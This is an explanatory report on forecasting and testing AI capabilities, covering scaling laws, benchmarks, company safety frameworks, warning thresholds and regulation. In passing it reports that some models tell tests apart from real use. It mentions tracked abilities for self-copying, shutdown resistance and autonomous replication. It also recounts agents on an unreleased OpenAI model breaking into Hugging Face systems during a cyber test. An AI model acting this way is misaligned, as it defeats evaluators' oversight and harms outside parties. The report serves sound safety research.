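# Forecasting and testing AI capabilities before they appear

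## What it means to test for an ability no model has yet

Capability forecasting means working out what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do before anyone builds them. Forecasters make predictions from smaller models, past trends or expert opinion, and evaluators test existing models for early signs of what later ones will manage. A capability, or ability, is what a model can do when people prompt it well, give it suitable tools and train it to do its best, which can be much more than it does in everyday use. Most of the interest comes from safety, because some abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, call for safeguards that take time to build.

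Developers often find out what a new model can do only once they have it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* observed in November 2026. OpenAI had faced this problem three months earlier, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. This meant that Astra might be able to find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software, or attack highly secure targets, without human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company based this on outside experts' assessments and preliminary tests from the previous several days. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI halted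 one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting its main safety rules.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous ability. At the "high" level, safeguards must be in place before the company deploys a model. At the "critical" level, they must also be in place during development. If a developer discovers a critical ability by testing a half-finished model, the safeguards should therefore already have been working. Late discovery was less of a problem for Anthropic, a rival developer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's internal testing of Claude Mythos Preview found a jump in the ability to build complete cyberattacks. Anthropic could still respond by restricting the release.

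Researchers need trials with human participants to measure how much more harm people could do with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such a trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models improve from week to week.

### How developers make a model, and what they can measure

A developer first pretrains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples. The network predicts each next token (roughly a word or part of one), and the developer adjusts its weights, the strengths of its connections, when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer then post-trains the resulting base model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After that, the developer may add tools such as a web browser, a memory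 or a place to run code, which turn the model into an agent that can carry out a task over many steps. The model can also be given more computing time when it is used. A model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering does better on hard problems than one that answers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, notes that since early 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at use. This complicates forecasting, because people can keep changing both after pretraining has ended.

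Two numbers describe pretraining. Training compute is the count of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. For the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year and had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. It measures an input, and two developers can get quite different models out of the same amount. Pretraining loss measures a result, namely how badly the base model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. For a text of N tokens it is

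L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model always gives the right token a probability of one half. With natural logarithms its loss is about 0.69. If it gives the right token only a quarter, the loss is about 1.39. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, as though the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

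Lower loss means better prediction, but in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that step-by-step reasoning sharply raises ability without lowering loss. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's loss chart. Most of the improvement between them therefore came from something other than lower loss.

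For tasks that people do care about, evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the history of one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test released in 2020 that covers subjects from history to law. Guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can hardly go higher legitimately, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another. The best score on a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

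A benchmark score also depends on a good deal besides the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, writes this out as an equation. Without its subscripts it reads

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε.

Y is the score and θ is the underlying ability. The function h stands for one version of one benchmark, p for the prompting or agent set-up, r for the computing budget, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for error. Any of these five can change the score even if the ability stays the same. The budget alone can matter a lot. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, capped its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In other experiments the institute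 has allowed up to 100 million tokens.

### Three forecasts that people run together

"What will AI be able to do?" can mean at least three things: what the next model will score on an existing test, when a model from any developer will reach a stated level, or what models will turn out to do that nobody is testing for.

A developer is best placed to predict how its next model will score. It knows how much compute it will use, it has smaller models to compare, and it will see within months whether it was right. This works well for overall loss, which developers can predict before training starts by using scaling laws, fitted formulas that link loss to compute, model size or data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that the same extrapolation can break down for a single ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026)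 describes the usual problem, which is that loss falls smoothly while an ability appears abruptly. Researchers call such abilities emergent.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using inexpensive tests to predict the results of slow or expensive ones, such as trials of harmful uplift. Researchers would fit U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ on older models, where U is the measured uplift and each BM is a public benchmark score. They would then run new human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a set limit. This is a sensible way to save time and money if the weights (β) fitted on older models still hold for the new one, but researchers can't be sure that they do.

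Forecasting when any model will reach a given level of ability means predicting a date and accounting for the whole industry. Costa argues that such a forecast needs a well-defined target, a quantity to measure progress against, comparable observations of both, and some allowance for changes in the measuring instrument. One possible target is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Of the 62 systems Costa selected, only seven have both a time horizon and a training-compute estimate, so a line fitted from compute to ability would rest on seven points. Developers of closed models mostly do not publish their compute, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack an estimate. The 35 systems with downloadable weights all have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon.

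Even a well-measured rate can change after a forecast is made. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, Shah reports, it put the figure at 4.7 months. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so it takes 32 months at the older rate and just under 19 at the newer one. A government that had planned on the first figure would have had about thirteen months less to prepare than it expected.

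Forecasters cannot extrapolate scores for an ability that nobody is testing for. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a historical example. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores fairly well, but would have had no way to anticipate that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. OpenAI is in a similar position with its own next models. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities as loss falls further, but does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

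### What a 2016 list left out

In 2016 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and could not do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) notes that the table left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. A forecaster could have correctly predicted steady improvement on every row and still missed most of the abilities that mattered.

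In an interview with Fortune (2017), Ng also gave a rule of thumb that AI can probably take over any mental task a person can do in less than a second. The rule doesn't imply that AI can't do longer tasks, but it gave nobody a reason to expect GPT-5, which by the estimate Lee cites could finish programming tasks that take a person about three hours.

Erdil argues that forecasters tend to assume AI will next master tasks resembling the ones it can already do. In 2013, economists expected computers to do well where programmers could write down the rules, but deep learning then succeeded without such rules. Later in the decade, it was common to think of AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, shortly before it started producing text and pictures. Erdil grants that extending past trends is often more reliable for tasks that models can already do a little. For tasks they can't yet do at all,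 Erdil recommends reasoning from the difficulty of the task, with the human brain as proof of what is possible.

The essay's worked example assumes that discovering a learning algorithm as good as the brain's takes some unknown amount of computing, between what the field has already used (at most about 10³⁰ operations) and a ceiling of 10⁴⁵ for the whole of evolution. It treats each of the fifteen factors of ten in between as equally likely. If the field's cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of discovering the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this for uncertainty about the model, then says the real figure should be well above the resulting 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The answer depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly, a choice no measurement supports. The example also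 forecasts only human-level AI in general and doesn't predict which ability will come first.

Erdil argues separately that machines should catch up with people soonest where they have plenty of data and where evolution gave people no especially efficient method, so sooner in scientific reasoning than in perception and movement. Pachocki reports that a recent OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. This fits Erdil's argument, though models were already improving fast at mathematics when Erdil wrote.

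The same results made an entry on a more recent list out of date within the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. This was a milder failure than the one in 2016, because the report had named it and OpenAI had already been giving its models open problems for more than a year when the ability appeared.

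### Where the evidence comes from

The cheapest way to get evidence about a larger model is to test smaller ones. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the larger size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such curves have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed patterns and may fail beyond the range tested. They help little with a task on which every small model scores zero, and outsiders seldom have the models needed to fit them.

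Tests on today's models can detect an ability while it is still weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes an assumption behind much safety planning, that evaluators will see the precursors of a dangerous ability, the easier skills that lead up to it, before the ability itself appears. This assumption needs to be checked for each ability. A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might have succeeded and some models now distinguish a test from real use. A passed test can overstate what a model can do. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort before anyone could use it in a real project.

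Trends over time give a rate of progress for abilities that have been measured for years. They become less reliable once the tests run out of hard problems. For example, Lee reports a best estimate of 12 hours for the length of programming task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The trend data also come from few evaluators. In Costa's sample, METR alone supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, so a flaw in its task set would affect most of the data.

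Forecasters can be asked about any ability, even one for which no test exists, but their answers vary a lot. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, while superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. People who work closely on the subject can also fail to foresee changes. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier rate (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3), and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

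A handful of organisations produce most of this evidence. The developers test their own models and share methods through a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has published guidance on when to test during training and which indicators might give early warning. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies fund most of its work and that the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Epoch AI collects data on compute, chips and benchmark scores and publishes an index of general capability. The UK AI Security Institute says in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has tracked cyber ability since 2023, and that as models improved it moved from questions in a chat window to hacking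 puzzles and then to simulated multi-step attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute gathers predictions from experts, some of which went into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The work follows a rough order, though evaluators often do several steps at once. First, someone has to choose which ability to watch and how early a warning must come to be useful. Developers then try to predict the ability from smaller or weaker models, while evaluators look for early signs of it in current models, trying to draw out everything each model can do. Analysts extrapolate trends in task length, combined benchmark scores and pretraining loss. Forecasters give probabilities for questions the measurements don't settle. Finally, someone has to check the predictions and test scores against what the models do in real work.

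## Choosing what to watch for and how early the warning must come

To assess the risk that AI causes a catastrophic cyberattack, evaluators need a question they can test directly, such as whether a model can find an unknown flaw in an up-to-date browser and turn it into a working attack without help. To arrive at such a question, they describe the harm and who would cause it, then look for the bottleneck, the ability whose scarcity currently prevents the harm. They split that ability into easier precursor tasks. Finally, they set a danger threshold, at which stronger safeguards must already be in place, and a lower warning threshold, which should leave enough time to build them.

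### From a feared outcome to a measurable ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for deciding which abilities to track closely. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and evaluators must be able to build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy.

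The demand for good tests means that dangers nobody yet knows how to measure get less attention. OpenAI keeps a second list for abilities that don't meet the criteria, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. It promises research on these but has not set High and Critical levels for them.

Finding the bottleneck means asking what stops people now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, treats the expertise of a few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, as the main barrier to new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It therefore sets its threshold at a model that would let a well-funded team develop such a weapon without recruiting one of them. If the main barrier is something else, such as laboratory skill or materials, a model could cross this threshold without making an attack much more likely.

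### Cyberattack as a worked case

OpenAI is concerned about attackers breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. The bottleneck is the supply of zero-day exploits, working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about, which skilled people find slowly. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" level if it removes such bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "critical" if it can do this to many hardened systems with no human help. "High" is therefore both the danger threshold for releasing a model and a warning that "critical" may be next.

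The easiest precursor tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved from 27% success on these puzzles in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach "high". In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "high", so OpenAI had about two months' notice from the puzzles.

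A harder precursor is writing an attack for a flaw that someone else has already found. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests this. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the ability itself by having Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

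OpenAI reached "high" in February. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical". OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. The August warning therefore came six months after OpenAI reached "high" and only 27 days before the release.

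Six months is a useful amount of notice, and OpenAI did strengthen its cyber safeguards with each launch in that time. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update its framework, the rules that the warning was for, before any model reached "critical". But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August.

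### Three company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the published safety policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies define dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with them. The three best-known are Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in the two documents above, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025, under revision) |
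|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | "High" and "critical" for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Timing | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Early-warning tests, frequent enough to give notice | Automated tests before any release that might reach a new level; deeper expert studies where needed |
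| Margin | No fixed number | An alert before the critical level | No fixed number; "high" comes before "critical" |

Google DeepMind has built warning thresholds most directly into its rules. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test models often enough to alert staff when one was approaching a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) added that the company applies some safeguards before a model reaches that level. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new tracked levels but objected that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

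OpenAI ties most testing to release. It can also test an unfinished model if its forecasts suggest that the model may pose a severe risk, so a forecast that misses the risk could delay testing. Anthropic mainly follows a fixed schedule. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly.

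The companies also differ in what they do once a model crosses a threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. So even a forecaster who correctly predicts when a model will cross either company's threshold can't tell from the threshold alone which safeguards will be in place.

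### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a danger level. The company will count it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. To meet this second criterion, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the fastest rate of progress that it saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

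Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. If developers triple their compute in a year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that doubled its rate of progress would gain a factor of 81 in one year, not 18.

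The threshold's wording has had to be revised repeatedly. Anthropic explains that readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether the threshold meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These differ because doubling the input need not double the output. In July the company also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace level.

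Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes a podcast, METR later put the figure at about two. Anthropic then stated, within a few months of its August report, that it had crossed the threshold. The statement appeared in a filing for its stock-market launch and was based on the current pace and on what Anthropic expected from its next models. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. Including expected progress in the definition should have made the warning come earlier, but a small change in the data can move an estimate near 2 across the threshold.

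OpenAI's "critical" level for self-improvement would come much later. One way to reach it is to make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep that up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the fast progress will have been under way for months before anyone can confirm it. It names a research agent better than any human scientist as a leading indicator. Its "high" level would give an earlier warning. A model reaches that level when it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI says it will need to have made significant progress on security and safety research by that point.

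### What the law adds

European and American lawmakers have turned parts of this practice into legal duties. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes furthest on forecasting. Signatories define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. The Code also calls for a safety margin that allows for weak testing and for improvements after the assessment.

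California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it has no such requirement to estimate dates. Developers must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which could give officials some notice before a release. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to be close to California's law.

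Companies have begun to write separate documents for these purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May for California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It explained that the legal document, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on specific compute thresholds. Compliance is a modest standard, and METR (2025), which released a free template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

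### How far below the danger level

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to retest its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements in post-training, and to keep a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous one. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. The 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced the fourfold rule with the current cycle of risk reports.

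A buffer set as a fixed multiple of compute gives less warning time when progress is faster, as Anthropic's own illustration shows. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. At the doubled rate of progress, it lasts just under five, but the people building safeguards still need as many months as before.

It makes more sense to start from the time the safeguards need. Call this T, and let d be the time in which the ability doubles. During T the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). Evaluators should also allow for a factor g by which better prompting, tools or fine-tuning might later improve on the test result. Then

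warning threshold = danger threshold ÷ (g × 2^(T/d)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards take 6 months to build and the ability doubles every 3.6 months. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, while the safeguards are being built. Allowing another factor of 2 for better elicitation brings the total to about 6.3, so the warning should come at about one-sixth of the danger level. If the danger level were a 40-hour task, evaluators should give the warning when models can complete tasks of a little over 6 hours.

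With a doubling time of 7 months and everything else the same, the ability grows by a factor of only 1.8 in the 6 months. The total growth factor is then about 3.6, so a planner can set the alarm for when models manage 11-hour tasks. If the true doubling time turns out to be 3.6 months, the planner will have about 3 months to do 6 months' work, assuming that the better elicitation also arrives.

Infrequent testing also uses up lead time. If evaluators run the test every 3 months, a model may have passed the warning level almost 3 months before anyone notices. The builders then need the warning 9 months ahead instead of 6. At the faster rate, this raises the total factor from 6.3 to 11.3 and puts the warning level at about 3.5 hours.

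The calculation needs a measure that can meaningfully double, such as task length, at least in principle. The percentage of puzzles solved is unsuitable because it can't double from 76%. The formula also assumes steady growth, whereas abilities improve in jumps when new models appear. A model seven times as good as the last could pass both thresholds in the example at once. A developer can guard against this by testing partly trained versions, or by treating the next model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, as OpenAI decided to do for cybersecurity in December 2025.

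### When a precursor misleads

A model can pass a test of every precursor skill and still lack the full ability. OpenAI's tests divide making a biological weapon into five stages. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model succeeds at each stage 80% of the time and that failures are independent. It completes the whole sequence 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 33%. At 95% a stage, it completes the sequence about 77% of the time. Scores on the separate stages can therefore be high well before the model can reliably complete the whole sequence, and a fairly small further rise in those scores can then greatly increase how often it does.

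A model can also gain the ability without posing the expected danger. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated autonomous replication (roughly, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later, it concluded that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not call for them. It kept the test as a warning checkpoint that prompts further evaluation and faster preparation.

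The opposite error is more worrying. If a person can do the one step that the model fails, the model is dangerous as an assistant long before it can complete the task alone. A model may also reach the outcome by a route that the evaluators did not think of, or the chosen test may not reflect an improvement in the ability. In mathematics, for example, 80,000 Hours reports that METR found models' test scores were not improving much faster, even as AI was solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

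Evaluators who raise the alarm when a model passes any one of several precursors will miss less but have more false alarms than those who wait until it passes all of them. OpenAI tries to limit both kinds of error by starting with quick automated tests, for which it fixes in advance a score that suggests a threshold may be near. It then calls on experts for slower studies when the result needs checking.

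### False alarms and missed ones

How readily evaluators should raise the alarm depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of preparing for an ability that does not arrive, and M the additional loss if it arrives when nobody has prepared. If the chance of its arriving is p, preparing is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one (an invented ratio), developers should start preparing once the chance of the capability appearing passes 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This threshold assumes that preparation is all or nothing, but a developer can begin with steps that take few resources, such as designing the safeguards, and leave the more demanding ones until the evidence is stronger.

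OpenAI's response to Astra gives some idea of F, although that alarm turned out to be justified. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Much of the company's research was still paused eleven days after the alarm, and its largest training run did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some users' legitimate work, including defending systems against attack. A developer that went through this several times because of false alarms would have good reason to trust its thresholds less.

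The harm from missed alarms is harder to estimate. Anthropic warned investors that it may discover some abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). That expense doesn't include losses to anyone outside the company.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not rated the model "critical", so the stricter rules for that level did not apply. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

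## Predicting a large model's scores from small ones

To forecast a large model's score on a task, a developer fits two curves to results from a series of small models. The first links pretraining loss to compute, and the developer extends it to the large model's compute. The second converts the predicted loss into a score. The small models must be trained on the same mix of data and use the same kind of network, so that only the scale changes.

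### From compute to loss

The usual formula for the first curve is

L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. A sets how far above that floor the small models start, and α sets how quickly the gap closes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.8 and that runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations reach losses of 2.80, 2.594 and 2.431. The gaps above the floor are 1.000, 0.794 and 0.631. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by about 0.794, which is 10^(−0.1), so α is 0.1, and A is 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 100 times the compute of the largest run, so its gap should be 0.631 × 0.794 × 0.794, or about 0.398, and its loss about 2.20.

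In practice nobody knows E, so the developer has to estimate it from the same few runs. The table gives the losses the curve predicts when the developer assumes a value for E and refits A and α to the three runs.

| Assumed E | Loss at 10²² | Loss at 10²⁴ | Loss at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.429 | 2.166 | 1.977 |
| 1.8 (correct) | 2.431 | 2.198 | 2.051 |
| 2.1 | 2.434 | 2.258 | 2.175 |

All three curves pass within 0.01 of every run, so the developer would struggle to tell them apart. But the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts grows from 0.005 at 10²² to 0.09 at 10²⁴ and 0.20 at 10²⁶.

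Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. When they repeated a fit with independent sets of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. They also found that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (weights) and tested them on models with 268 million. They saw no scaling law with 4 combinations of settings per size, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error at the test size by 98%. Even the test models were tiny by current standards, so the study can't show how far beyond that size such a curve would hold.

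Compute alone is sometimes too coarse an input. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so the same budget can buy a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. Many developers therefore fit

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

instead. The choice of formula can matter even over short distances. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several formulas fitted to 400 runs, using each to predict seven larger runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute. The formula above did substantially worse than two newer ones.

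### From loss to a score

Scores on a task usually start near the level of guessing, climb, and then flatten out near the maximum. A common choice for the second curve is therefore a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

S is the score, b the score from guessing, a + b the highest possible score, L₀ the loss at the middle of the climb, and k its steepness. Suppose a test has four options per question, with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.3 and k = 10. The three small models above would then score about 25.5%, 29% and 41%, and the large one, with a predicted loss of 2.20, would score 80%. Assuming an E of 1.5 would have raised the forecast to 84%, and assuming 2.1 would have lowered it to 70%. An uncertainty of less than 0.1 in the loss therefore produces an uncertainty of 14 percentage points in the score. The real uncertainty would be larger, since the developer would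 also have to fit the sigmoid to models that score at most 41%.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They predicted task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the right answers, instead of overall loss. They fitted the second curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and score, most of them from checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

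The forecasts for both targets were within 2 points on four of the eight multiple-choice tasks, including MMLU. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. When the researchers predicted scores directly from model size and data, without first predicting the loss, the average error was over 30 points, which strongly supports using two steps.

The results slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had left out two tasks that looked too noisy. They also scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. The small models could not have forecast scores in the more familiar format, in which a model reads the options and picks a letter, because that format gives no useful signal until models have several billion parameters.

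### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the loss formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made this prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

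OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Here it went straight from compute to success, with the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were almost as good. On the easiest group GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

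Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable for a first attempt, but a safety team would most want forecasts for the problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models did worse as they grew larger but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts because it did not publish GPT-4's compute or size.

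*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The fitted constants change with k, so a forecaster can choose a k that makes the trend easier to predict. Changing k also changes what is being forecast, but the chance of success over several attempts may be more relevant where a user can check each attempt and try again, as an attacker often can.

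### Why many task scores don't follow the curve

Multiple-choice scoring weakens the link between compute and score. A model gives a probability to each answer, and the evaluator marks the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability among the options. More training usually makes the correct answer more likely, but it also changes the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model would then get a question wrong that it previously got right, even though the correct answer became more likely.

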